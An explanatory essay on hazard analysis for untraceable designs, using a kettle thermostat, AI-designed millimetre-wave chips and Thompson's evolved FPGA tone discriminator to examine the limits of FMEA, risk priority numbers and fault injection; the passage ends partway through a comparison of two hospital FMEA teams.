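# Hazard analysis of designs whose working principles reviewers cannot trace

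## What a hazard analysis needs to know about a design

Hazard analysis means working out, before anyone gets hurt, how a machine, process or piece of software could cause harm. Engineers do it for aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and household goods, and use the results to decide which safeguards a product gets and what to test. It is the first step of the eight-step safety assessment in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), and the later steps (risk estimates, safeguards, written requirements, testing) build on its findings. The National Academies also say that safety analysis depends on "correct and complete knowledge of all aspects of the system".

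In practice, teams never have quite "complete knowledge" of a design, and they usually manage without it. The missing knowledge matters more now that evolutionary algorithms and machine learning produce designs that work well in bench tests but whose makers cannot say how they work. For those designs, it helps to know which parts of the "complete knowledge" a hazard analysis actually uses.

A hazard is a system state that, together with some surrounding conditions, can lead to harm. A failure happens when a part or function stops doing what it should. A failure mode is the particular way it fails, such as a valve sticking open, and a cause is what produces the failure mode. *IS 15550:2005* (2005), an Indian standard for one of the classical methods, recommends writing each function as a verb and a noun, and defines a failure mode as a way in which the product could fail to perform its function.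 By that definition, an analyst needs to know what a part is for in order to list the ways it might fail.

### From part to harm in an electric kettle

A kettle heats water with an electric element and switches itself off when the water boils. Ingenia's *How do kettles know when to switch off?* explains that the thermostat sits outside the water. A tube, often inside the handle, carries steam from the top of the kettle down to a disc made of two metals that expand by different amounts. The steam quickly heats the disc, which snaps from one curve to the other and disconnects the power. The thermostat is designed this way because water's boiling point falls by roughly half a degree for every 150 metres of altitude. At 1,500 metres water boils at about 95°C, so a thermostat sitting in the water and set to 100°C would never trip.

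An analyst might start with the disc. Its function is to disconnect the supply when the water boils, and one failure mode is that the contacts stay closed. Worn metal could cause that, but so could a lid that is not properly shut or a kettle so full that water gets into the steam tube. Philips (2021) warns its customers about both of these last two causes, neither of which involves a broken part. In each case the element keeps heating and the water boils off, and the resulting hazard is a live element in an empty kettle.

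Whether heating a kettle without water leads to harm depends on other conditions. The University of Maryland's *We all make assumptions…* points out that a kettle without water makes no steam, so the first thermostat never trips. Kettles commonly have a second thermostat for this case. A Russell Hobbs manual describes such a cut-out, which switches a dry kettle off and resets once the kettle has cooled. For a fire to start, the cut-out has to fail too, and there has to be something to burn. Fire is a realistic outcome. Immersion heaters are a different device with the same kind of hazard, and in July 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2026) warned the owners of about 98,000 of them that the heaters can ignite within minutes when partly or wholly out of water.

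The handle's function is to hold the kettle, and if it comes off, hot water can spill. According to CPSC's 2026 recall notice, *ZWILLING JA Henckels Aktiengesellschaft Recalls Electric Water Kettles*, the manufacturer had 163 reports of handles separating or loosening and one report of a second-degree burn. The gap between those numbers illustrates the difference between a failure and a harm. To burn somebody, the kettle also has to be hot, reasonably full and close enough for the water to reach them when the handle comes off.

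If the analyst had assumed, quite naturally, that the thermostat sits in the water, the analysis would have looked just as thorough. It would have covered limescale on the sensor and use at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature, but it would have left out the open lid.

Engineers have four classical methods for organising this kind of reasoning. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces each failure's effect on the whole product. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team writes down what each section of the system should do, then applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For example, "steam reaches the disc" becomes "no steam reaches the disc", and the team looks for causes and consequences. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unwanted event, such as a kitchen fire, and works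 back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst describes the system as controllers that give commands and looks for commands that would be dangerous in some context, such as keeping the power on in an empty kettle.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The kettle analyst used three kinds of knowledge, which are easy to confuse because with a kettle they all come together.

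- **The parts and their connections.** There is a disc, a tube, a pair of contacts, and the tube runs from the top of the kettle to the disc. A drawing gives this, or a hacksaw.
- **What each part contributes.** The tube is there so that the disc gets hot only when the water boils, at whatever temperature that happens.
- **Behaviour at the inputs and outputs.** Fill the kettle, press the switch, and after a few minutes it boils and clicks off. Anyone with a stopwatch and a thermometer can learn this without opening the case.

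Testing a design's behaviour can reveal many hazards even if the tester doesn't know how the design works. *Safety international standards and more*, a page by the kettle-control maker Strix, lists the company's own requirements as 12,000 cycles of filling, boiling, switching off and emptying, and 250 cycles of switching the appliance on empty. The safety standard requires 2 of each. A tester who knew nothing about steam tubes would probably think of testing an empty kettle, since people switch kettles on empty at home. But the same tester could run 12,000 flawless boils with the lid shut and conclude that the kettle always switches itself off. Knowing what the tube does would give the tester a reason to try it with the lid open.

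A design is untraceable if people can build and test it but its reviewers cannot say how each part contributes to its behaviour. Sometimes the parts list is also unreliable because the drawing omits a connection that matters, as happened with an evolved tone-detecting circuit in the 1990s.

No document explains how an untraceable design works, which makes it different from a secret one. Few kettle owners could describe the control in the base, but the manufacturer can, and a reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can read the drawings. The problem is also separate from size, since an untraceable design can be very small. No single person understands a whole airliner, but for any given bracket somebody can explain what it holds up, and a large enough team can divide the analysis along those lines.

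### The Princeton chips

A current example is a set of wireless chips from Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* dates the paper on them, in Nature Communications, to 30 December 2024. The chips handle millimetre waves, the very high radio frequencies that 5G modems and some radars use. At those frequencies, the shape of the metal on the chip guides, splits and filters the signal. An engineer would normally pick a known shape and tune it.

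The Princeton group used a search to choose each chip's layout. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, each layout is a grid of cells with two possible values, from 10 by 10 cells for a chip 200 micrometres wide up to 25 by 25 for one 500 micrometres wide. The researchers trained a neural network for each size to predict a layout's electromagnetic behaviour from an image of it. They then generated 4,000 random layouts, kept those whose predicted behaviour came closest to the target, changed them at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process.

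The behaviour in question is mostly a set of scattering parameters. For a structure with several ports (the places where a signal can enter or leave), engineers write

$$b = S\,a,$$

where $a$ lists the waves going in at each port, $b$ lists the waves coming out, and the entry $S_{21}$ gives the share of a wave entering port 1 that leaves through port 2. There is one such matrix for every frequency. It is input-output knowledge in a very pure form, since nothing about the inside of the structure appears in it, and the search optimised for nothing else.

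The group fabricated a handful of the designs, and these performed much as the networks had predicted. A chip 300 micrometres wide took about six minutes to design, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. Sullivan (2025), in *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, Princeton Engineering's own account, adds that the researchers combined such structures with ordinary circuits to make broadband amplifiers. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023) reports measurements of an earlier amplifier from the same group. It covered 30 to 94 gigahertz, a very wide band, with a saturated output of 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (roughly 47 to 89 milliwatts) and a power-added efficiency of 16 to 24.7 per cent. According to Live Science, many of the layouts the algorithm produced did not work.

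Kaushik Sengupta, the electrical engineer who led the research, told Sullivan that the structures look random and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". He also said that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms, and that this is beyond anyone's comprehension. A grid of 25 by 25 cells does allow $2^{625}$ layouts, or about $10^{188}$, while the usual estimate for atoms in the observable universe is around $10^{80}$. But the number of possible layouts does not show that any one of them is incomprehensible. People understand novels, for example, although there are more possible novels than atoms. The finished layout is 625 binary values, which fit on an index card, and the physics is ordinary electromagnetism that a simulator can compute cell by cell.

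Sengupta contrasts the search with classical design, in which engineers put the elements together piece by piece so that the signal flows where they want it. Each piece therefore has a function. The search treats the chip as a single object and doesn't assign functions to its parts. An engineer can know exactly where the metal is in a patch of the grid and still have nothing to write in the "function" column. By the definition in *IS 15550:2005*, the "failure mode" column then stays empty too.

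How far reviewers can trace a design's working principles is a matter of degree. Sengupta's remark is a designer's judgement in a press-office article, and a patient engineer with plots of the electric field might well work out part of how the design works. Live Science also notes that conventional millimetre-wave chips are often too complex for anyone to understand fully, which is one reason their designers start from templates that worked before and change them cautiously.

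A laboratory amplifier is unlikely to injure anybody, but a product built around such a chip could. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* announces a project of nearly $10 million, led by Sengupta, to automate the design of wireless chips, and names self-driving cars and health care among the technologies that need them. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes a 3D-printed power splitter with a computer-generated shape. Radar and sensing systems rely on components of this kind. These are intended uses for a class of part, and a prototype is still some way from use in a car's collision radar. But if a radar did include such a part, its hazard analyst would have to decide what to write about the part.

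### An untraceable product and an untraceable component

Engineers use the phrase "black box" for several different things, which causes trouble in a hazard analysis. In *HFORD* (2026), a paper on designing millimetre-wave chip elements, the black boxes are the models that generate the layouts. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (Zhou, Chang and Widén, 2026) uses the term for an amplifier design method in which a neural network replaces the electromagnetic simulator. In both cases the model is used before fabrication, and the metal pattern it helps to choose contains no AI.

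Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, distinguish the AI tool, which may be a black box, from the products it designs, which may become black boxes as well. Either can occur without the other. A large neural network that nobody understands might propose a plain steel bracket that any structural engineer can check, while a short, simple evolutionary search program can produce a layout that nobody can explain. A hazard analysis of the product depends on whether reviewers can trace how the product itself works.

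The National Academies deal with another case, in which the AI is built into the machine. A car with a learned object detector is mostly traceable. Engineers know what the cameras, the decision logic and the brakes contribute, and they know what the detector is for and where its output goes. But they cannot trace how the detector reaches that output, and it can fail in ways they could not predict from its function. For example, one classifier for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background.

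The two cases require different work from the analyst. A chip has a few ports, and a laboratory can sweep frequency, power and temperature across them. A detector takes in images of the open world, and since nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, the National Academies conclude that its specification will always be incomplete and that verification has to rely on testing. A trained network does not wear out the way metal can crack or corrode, but the world can change until it no longer matches the training data. If only a component is untraceable, the analyst can assume it might produce any output and check whether the rest of the machine can handle it. If the whole product is untraceable, the analyst cannot isolate the untraceable part within it, so any safeguard has to be outside the product. The Princeton layouts can be an untraceable product for the chip's maker and an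 untraceable component, with no AI in it, for the maker of a car radar.

Göpfert and colleagues argue that if a design is too hard to understand, "its safety and potential consequences cannot be sufficiently determined". They want thorough testing as well as "explainable design", because human understanding is fallible. They describe their considerations as theoretical and in need of empirical research. The open lid supports their view, but their principle is too coarse, because different safety questions need different amounts of understanding. If a chip's power supply cannot deliver more than a watt, the chip cannot give off more than a watt of heat for long, whatever the layout does with the current, so an analyst can limit the fire risk without explaining a single cell of the grid. That argument does not help determine whether the same chip, in a car's radar, will drop out for half a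 second on a cold morning.

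## An evolved circuit that its makers could only partly explain

The evolved tone detector of the 1990s, whose drawing omitted a connection, is small and harmless. But two engineers spent months taking it apart, so it gives a fair idea of how much reviewers can learn about an untraceable design. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Adrian Thompson made it at the University of Sussex. He used a genetic algorithm, a search much like the Princeton group's, which makes each new generation of candidate designs by recombining the better ones and changing them at random.

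The candidates were settings for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that engineers can rewire by writing bits into its memory. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a 64 by 64 array of cells. Each cell could apply a simple logic function to signals from its four neighbours and pass on the result, or pass a neighbour's signal straight through. A design took 1,800 bits, or 18 per cell. None of the settings could damage the chip, so the program could try any of them.

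The circuit had to distinguish two square-wave tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this trivial, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. A cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. According to Thompson, many people thought the task impossible.

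He started with 50 random strings of bits. To score a design, his equipment loaded it onto the real chip and played ten half-second tones in random order, five at each frequency, while an integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. Apart from a scaling factor, the score was

$$\text{fitness} \propto \left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,$$

where $i_t$ is the integrator's reading for tone $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the five 1 kHz tones and the five 10 kHz tones. Thompson chose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. Everything in the formula comes from the voltage at one output pin. As with the Princeton chips, the search optimised behaviour and nothing else.

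The best of the first 50 designs put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the leading design was mostly copying its input to its output, and by generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson said "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and he continued the run to about generation 5,000. Each test took five seconds. The whole experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

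### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson began his analysis by tracing every path in the wiring that could lead to the output. He then excluded the cells and wires that were on none of these paths, about half of the total.

Thompson then tested the cells by fault injection, deliberately altering a part to see how the whole system responds. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and ran the tones again. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp on and tried another. The automatic test missed some cells because clamping any one of them had too little effect to detect, although clamping several together did noticeable damage. For those cells, he watched an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

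Thompson clamped as many cells as possible, which left 32 unclamped. He had already removed a few of these from the wiring diagram. Clamping one of those few, in the top-left corner, produced stray pulses or a short delay. Clamping another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its result as an input. Thompson suggested that the cells might be affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

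For a hazard analyst, this is worse than not knowing what a part is for. Analysts can normally rely on the list of parts and connections, but here it led to the wrong conclusion about which parts could affect the output. An evolved circuit can even depend on something outside the chip. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes another evolved circuit, from the engineer Paul Layzell, that was supposed to oscillate at a chosen frequency. It had no working oscillator. It picked up the hum of a nearby computer, which would not have been on any parts list for the circuit, and passed that hum to the oscilloscope.

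Human designers avoid such surprises by functional decomposition, the piece-by-piece method that Sengupta contrasted with his search. They restrict how the parts interact so that each part can be understood separately, and repeat this at each level. Thompson points out that nothing in his genetic algorithm favored this, so the finished circuit has many feedback loops and no obvious modules. Sekanina (2005), in *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, describes the same difference from a computer scientist's perspective. A conventional engineer has an abstract model of the device before building it, and can say which internal voltage represents which step of the computation. The person who sets up an evolutionary search specifies only the inputs and outputs, so there is no model to compare with the circuit's internal workings.

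### What heat and a second chip did

The circuit is well known, but its sensitivity to temperature has been exaggerated. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, it worked only at the specific temperature of the laboratory. Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10-degree range that the population had experienced during the run. With the chip's case at 31.2°C, the output was steadily high for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for every frequency below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around both tones. He then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. These changes moved the thresholds, and the output for one of the two tones briefly flicked to the wrong value for a small fraction of the time.

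The failure modes "stops working outside the laboratory" and "confuses nearby frequencies when hot" call for different safeguards. The second is arguably easier to manage, because the shift is gradual and an engineer can measure the remaining margin.

The best design's score fell by about 7 per cent when it was moved to a different region of the same chip. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in that region, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance there. The best design also performed worse on a second, nominally identical chip.

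### Looking for the timer

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson and Layzell then drew it as an ordinary logic diagram, provisionally assuming that each cell was behaving as a logic gate. This assumption was doubtful because the circuit was full of uncontrolled feedback loops, but it held for half of every cycle. Some logic gates have an input that can overrule the others. For example, a 0 on one input of an AND gate makes the output 0 regardless of the other inputs. Whenever the incoming tone was high, a cascade of such gates broke the feedback loops in two of the circuit's three sections, here called A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in those sections settled to a fixed value and stayed there until the tone went low. The third section, C, was a loop that held the circuit's output steady.

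The engineers also found that the output changed only within 200 nanoseconds after the tone's signal went from high to low. The circuit was measuring how long each high pulse lasted, about 500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone. It therefore appeared to time each pulse without any internal activity during the pulse.

They found that hard to believe and checked it in several ways:

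- They monitored the chip's power consumption, which rises when internal voltages change. During a pulse it fell back to its resting level.
- They routed internal signals to outside pins, one at a time. This sometimes altered or stopped the circuit, but they observed at least one signal from each feedback loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity during the pulse.
- They built a small detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside. It caught none.
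- They simulated the circuit, with many variations in its delays and stray capacitances. The simulation never told the tones apart, though it did agree that the circuit went quiet within tens of nanoseconds.
- They rebuilt the circuit from separate chips with similar relative delays. That version did not work either.

To understand the circuit, its makers also studied its first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, this ancestor's output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

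The engineers could work out most of the final circuit from this. When a pulse ends, section A starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Sections B and C turn the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady high or low. The puzzling unconnected cells lie on or beside the paths from A to the other two sections, and they affect the circuit by fine-tuning the delays on those paths. Changing the delays in a simulation of B and C had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* attributes the cells' influence to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", which Thompson had offered only as one possibility. The later work explains more conventionally what the cells do, but not how a cell with no connection alters a delay.

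Thompson and Layzell still could not identify what changes in the silicon during the pulse and sets section A's starting state. They ruled out hidden circuit activity, heating, and metastability (a gate hovering between 0 and 1). Their best guess was a slow change of charge on some stray capacitance. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a later review of the field, list some of the circuit's mechanisms as not fully understood.

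### A safety question that needed only part of the explanation

Thompson and Layzell also considered the practical question of whether the circuit could suddenly change its behaviour after working properly for a long time. Some circuits do this because of their own internal dynamics, with no outside cause. A genetic algorithm that tests each design for five seconds cannot detect a fault that first appears after a week.

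They concluded that it was highly unlikely, because of what happens when the tone is high. Write $w_n$ for the length of the $n$th pulse and $x_n$ for the circuit's internal state as that pulse ends. In a circuit with free-running feedback, the state depends on everything that came before:

$$x_n = F(w_n,\, x_{n-1}).$$

If the circuit's state carries over from one cycle to the next, a small disturbance can grow over millions of cycles. If each high half-cycle instead forces the circuit back to the same state, $x_n = F(w_n)$, so the result depends only on the current pulse's input, $w_n$. A disturbance then lasts at most one cycle, or a millisecond for the slower tone. A circuit that handles each kind of pulse correctly today has no internal memory that could cause it to drift into errors next month.

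This is a good argument, and it resembles the one about a chip whose power supply cannot deliver more than a watt. The engineers chose one way the circuit could go wrong, worked out which fact would rule it out, and established that fact without needing to know what section A's timer was.

The argument still required considerable knowledge of the circuit. It depends on the logic diagram, the discovery that a high input breaks the loops, and probing that confirmed the silence. An engineer who had only swept the inputs and recorded the outputs could not have made it. The argument was also available partly by luck, since the fitness score did not require a high input to break the loops.

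The reset is not quite complete either. Section C keeps the previous answer through the pulse, which does no harm because the circuit replaces that answer when the pulse ends. The unidentified quantity in section A is a greater concern. It must survive the reset because it stores the pulse's length, and if it also retained a little of earlier pulses, the circuit's behaviour would again depend on its history. The circuit could recognise a pulse with as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side, which suggests that very little carries over from one pulse to the next. But a residue that built up over hours could escape that test, and nobody can calculate how fast it would build up without knowing what the quantity is.

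The argument also assumes that pulses keep arriving. Suppose a machine used the circuit as a remote stop control, with 1 kHz for "run" and 10 kHz for "stop". If a fault held the input high, sections A and B would freeze and section C would keep outputting "run". If the input stayed low, the resets would cease and the loops in section A could oscillate until the pulses resumed. Thompson left no gaps between his test tones, so the search never selected for good behaviour without a tone. An engineer could deal with both cases, without understanding the 32 cells, by adding a separate device that stops the machine when the tone disappears.

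The argument does not cover ageing, temperature or differences between chips, because these change $F$ itself. Resetting the state a thousand times a second does not help if the rule for timing a pulse has shifted. The unexplained timer matters most here, because if it is a stray capacitance, an engineer would want to know how that capacitance changes over ten years of use, but nobody knows which capacitance to measure.

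Later experiments suggest that these are the more serious hazards for circuits of this type. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports evolved oscillators whose frequency depended on the temperature and the individual chip. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. It gave no output on two of them and a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero. After refrigeration at 7°C, the output took several minutes to appear. These oscillators have no incoming tone to reset them, so the argument that worked for Thompson's circuit doesn't apply to them.

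Some of the variation comes from working without a clock, which affects hand-designed circuits as well as evolved ones. When Whitley and colleagues loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips, its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent, which is a much smaller problem than a dead output.

Few people could check Thompson and Layzell's findings because Xilinx discontinued the chip. Its successors had secret configuration formats, and Whitley and colleagues say this halted the research for nearly two decades. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a new tone discriminator on a current chip and a method that tries designs more than 130 times as fast as earlier work on modern FPGAs.

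Gordon and Bentley describe a later, similar experiment in which Thompson and Layzell let the search use or ignore a 6 MHz clock signal and scored each design under a range of operating conditions. The resulting circuit used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behaviour exactly. Reviewers therefore had a model that matched the hardware, which they never had for the first circuit. The circuit was still strange, because the simulation showed large numbers of brief internal signals of a kind that human designers avoid.

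## Failure mode and effects analysis when effects cannot be traced

Thompson and Layzell spent months on one small circuit, but a product team usually has only a few meetings to fill in an FMEA worksheet. Each row of the worksheet describes one way a part can fail, from its cause to the harm it might do. Reliability engineers developed the method for American military equipment in the mid-twentieth century. Aircraft and car makers use it widely, and hospitals adopted it in the 1990s.

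Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the usual order of work. The analyst lists what a part has to do, how it could fail, and what would happen if it did, then the cause of the failure and the controls that might catch it. Along the way, the analyst scores from 1 to 10 how severe the effect is, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how hard it is to catch. Here is a row for the disc in the kettle, with invented scores.

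| Column | Entry for the kettle's disc | What the analyst needs in order to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Two-metal disc with contacts | A parts list |
| Function | Disconnect the supply when the water boils | An account of the mechanism |
| Failure mode | Contacts stay closed | The function, or a list of the ways such parts break |
| Local effect | The element stays on | The connections |
| System effect | The kettle boils dry and may start a fire | An account of the mechanism, or a test |
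| Cause | Worn metal, an open lid, an overfilled kettle | For the metal, knowledge of the part; for the lid and the filling, an account of the mechanism |
| Severity | 9 | The system effect, and where people use the product |
| Occurrence | 3 | Failure records for the part, and the habits of users |
| Detection | 5 | The signs that come before the harm |

When a design is untraceable, the first problem is filling in the function column. For Thompson's chip, this column should state what each cell contributes to telling the tones apart, which nobody could have written before the months of analysis. From the configuration bits, an analyst could write only which logic operation each cell performs, such as "combine the signals from two neighbours".

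Reviewers can still add entries to the failure mode column, because engineers know how particular technologies break. A logic cell can stick at 0 or at 1, and a metal track can crack. Lists of these failures are based on the physics of the part, so reviewers can use them even when nobody knows what the part is for. The lists omit every failure in which no part breaks, such as the kettle with its lid open.

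The system effect is the hardest entry to do without, because severity and much of the detection score depend on it. To fill it in, the analyst has to follow a fault from the part through the rest of the design to its output, and reviewers cannot describe that path in an untraceable design.

### Multiplying ranks

Most teams combine the three scores into a risk priority number,

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D,$$

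and deal with the highest numbers first. The kettle's disc gets 9 × 3 × 5 = 135. For this to work, a detection score of 10 has to mean that the failure almost always escapes notice. Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way round, from least to most likely to be caught, and with that wording an easily caught failure would gain priority.

A deeper problem is that the formula multiplies ranks. A score of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out the objections of the engineer J. B. Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and the largest after 1,000 is 900. An RPN of 60 can come from 24 different combinations of scores, which may call for quite different responses. A one-point disagreement about a score can also change the RPN by different amounts. Scores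 of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first product to 256 but the second only to 216.

Real scales make the mismatch plain. In *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), the occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01 per cent of cases to failures in more than 5 per cent. The top of that scale is at least 500 times as frequent as the bottom, whereas on a ten-point scale the formula counts it as ten times. If each step up the scale multiplies the frequency by roughly the same amount, the rank behaves like a logarithm, and the way to combine logarithms is to add them:

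$$\log(\text{expected harm}) = \log s + \log p + \log q,$$

where $s$ is the size of the harm, $p$ the frequency of the failure and $q$ the chance that nobody catches it. A team that multiplies the ranks is calculating something else.

Untraceable designs raise a further objection to the risk priority number (RPN) that better arithmetic would not remove. If the other scores are equal, a guessed occurrence score of 3 gives the same RPN as a 3 based on ten years of field records, and a manager who sees only the RPN cannot tell which was used.

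### A worksheet row for an unconnected cell

The evolved circuit shows how badly a carefully completed row can mislead. Suppose an analyst has only the wiring diagram and is filling in the row for the bottom-right cell, whose output no other cell uses. The analyst enters "none" for the function and "stuck at 0" and "stuck at 1" for the failure modes. Because no other cell uses the output, the analyst also enters "none" for both the local and system effects and scores the severity as 1. The RPN then cannot exceed 100 whatever the other two scores are, so the row ends up near the bottom of the list. Many analysts would not write the row at all, because they would first remove every part that lies on no path to the circuit's output, as Thompson did.

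When Thompson clamped that cell, the circuit's performance degraded severely. In the remote stop control imagined earlier, a similar failure might have kept the machine running after the operator told it to stop, so the correct severity rating would have been 9 or 10.

The analyst in this example follows the method without error, and the row contains no blank or question mark that would lead a second reviewer to check it. This makes the row more dangerous than an empty function column, which would show that somebody did not know the function.

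### Treating the whole design as one item

The obvious fallback is functional FMEA, in which the analyst lists the ways the whole design could fail to deliver its output, rather than listing its parts. The design's function is known even if the functions of its parts are not, because somebody specified it before the search began. General lists of failure types can help the analyst identify these failures. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* describes an older scheme that separates intermittent failures from extended ones and divides extended failures into partial and complete.

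For the stop control, the worksheet shrinks to a few rows:

- **The output stays at "run" after the operator sends "stop".** The machine keeps moving, and somebody may be inside it.
- **The output changes to "stop" unprompted.** The machine halts, which costs time and could be dangerous in the middle of a lift.
- **The output flickers.** The motor may start and stop repeatedly, or it may be too slow to respond at all.
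- **The output changes late.** The harm depends on how far the machine travels in the meantime.
- **The voltage settles between the two levels.** The result depends on how the next circuit reads it.

All of these entries describe effects on the surroundings, which the analyst can work out from the machine without knowing anything about the 32 cells. The analyst can then score severity in the usual way. The entries also lead directly to safeguards outside the circuit, such as a separate stop button that cuts the motor's supply.

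The cause and occurrence columns stay empty, though. If the analyst cautiously gives every row an occurrence score of 10, the team is in effect ranking the rows by severity and detection alone. That is tolerable when there are five rows and the team can add a safeguard for each. It helps much less in deciding whether the product is safe enough to sell, or which conditions to test, because test engineers normally get their ideas from a list of causes. An analyst with no causes also cannot tell whether two rows share one, such as a hot day that produces both the flicker and the missed stop.

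Analysts can fill the cause column with labels, but the labels may explain little. The worked example in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* treats a machine-learning model as one item in a clinical process, and reduces the causes of a wrong prediction to a hardware failure, an unstable model or an improper input. The paper concludes that such a system fits very smoothly into an FMEA. It does fit, but "unstable model" nearly restates "wrong prediction", so a doctor who reads it doesn't learn which patients are likely to get one.

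### Filling the effects column by breaking things

Fault injection lets an engineer return to analyzing individual parts by forcing a fault and recording its effect instead of deducing it. A single bench run would have corrected the row for the unconnected cell. Thompson left each harmless clamp in place because he wanted to find out which cells the circuit could do without. To fill in a worksheet, an engineer would remove each clamp before going on to the next row.

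Single faults are cheap to cover. But a worksheet of single faults would show "no effect" for the cells that did noticeable damage only when Thompson clamped several together. To find such effects the engineer has to try combinations, and for $n$ cells that can each stick at 0 or 1, the number of ways to have $k$ of them stuck is

$$N_k = \binom{n}{k}\,2^k.$$

The table applies this to Thompson's 100 cells and five-second tests. The last column uses five minutes per run because Thompson needed minutes to see rare spikes.

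| Faults at once | Number of runs | At 5 seconds a run | At 5 minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 17 minutes | 17 hours |
| 2 | 19,800 | 27.5 hours | 69 days |
| 3 | 1,293,600 | 75 days | 12 years |

Testing pairs is practical if the failures are obvious, but barely practical if they are rare. Testing triples for rare glitches would take too long even on a single chip. These times also cover only one chip at one temperature. Repeating the five-second pair tests at three temperatures on five chips would take about 17 days, and the results could well differ, since Thompson's best design did worse on a second chip.

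An engineer could reduce the number of tests by testing only the 32 cells that Thompson had to leave unclamped. There are 39,680 triples among those, which would take 55 hours at five seconds each. This is valid only if the other 68 cells never matter, and Thompson showed only that the circuit worked with those cells held at one particular set of values. Software testers cover every pair of input settings in a small number of runs by changing all the inputs at once. This method works poorly for broken parts because each run would clamp dozens of cells, almost certainly including some that the circuit needs, so nearly every run would show only a dead circuit.

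A faithful simulator would help more, since many computers could share the runs. Thompson and Layzell did not have one, as their simulation never distinguished the tones. For the Princeton chips, however, a simulator can calculate the field in any layout. A grid of 25 by 25 cells with two possible values each has 625 possible single-cell faults and 195,000 possible two-cell faults, and analysts could simulate these without building any of the faulty chips.

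Even a complete set of runs covers only the faults that the engineer knows how to inject. Clamping a cell imitates a dead cell well but a slightly slowed cell poorly, and the evolved circuit depended on fine differences in delay. Ageing would alter all 100 cells slightly rather than one completely. Fault injection also provides no data for the occurrence column, because breaking a part on purpose does not show how often it breaks by itself.

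### Two teams, one process

Functional FMEA and fault injection are attempts to recover what an ordinary FMEA would have provided, so it matters how good an ordinary FMEA is. Shebl's doctoral thesis at the University of London, *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (2010), describes an unusually direct test of this. Two teams at two hospitals in the same National Health Service trust separately analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. Of the 70 staff Shebl invited, 14 took part, and each team included at least one senior doctor, nurse and pharmacist. The same leader and facilitator ran both sets of meetings without joining the discussion, and each team had to reach a consensus at every step.

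The teams agreed on the main steps of the process. They agreed on little else.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Lowest and highest RPN | 12 and 168 | 32 and 576 | |

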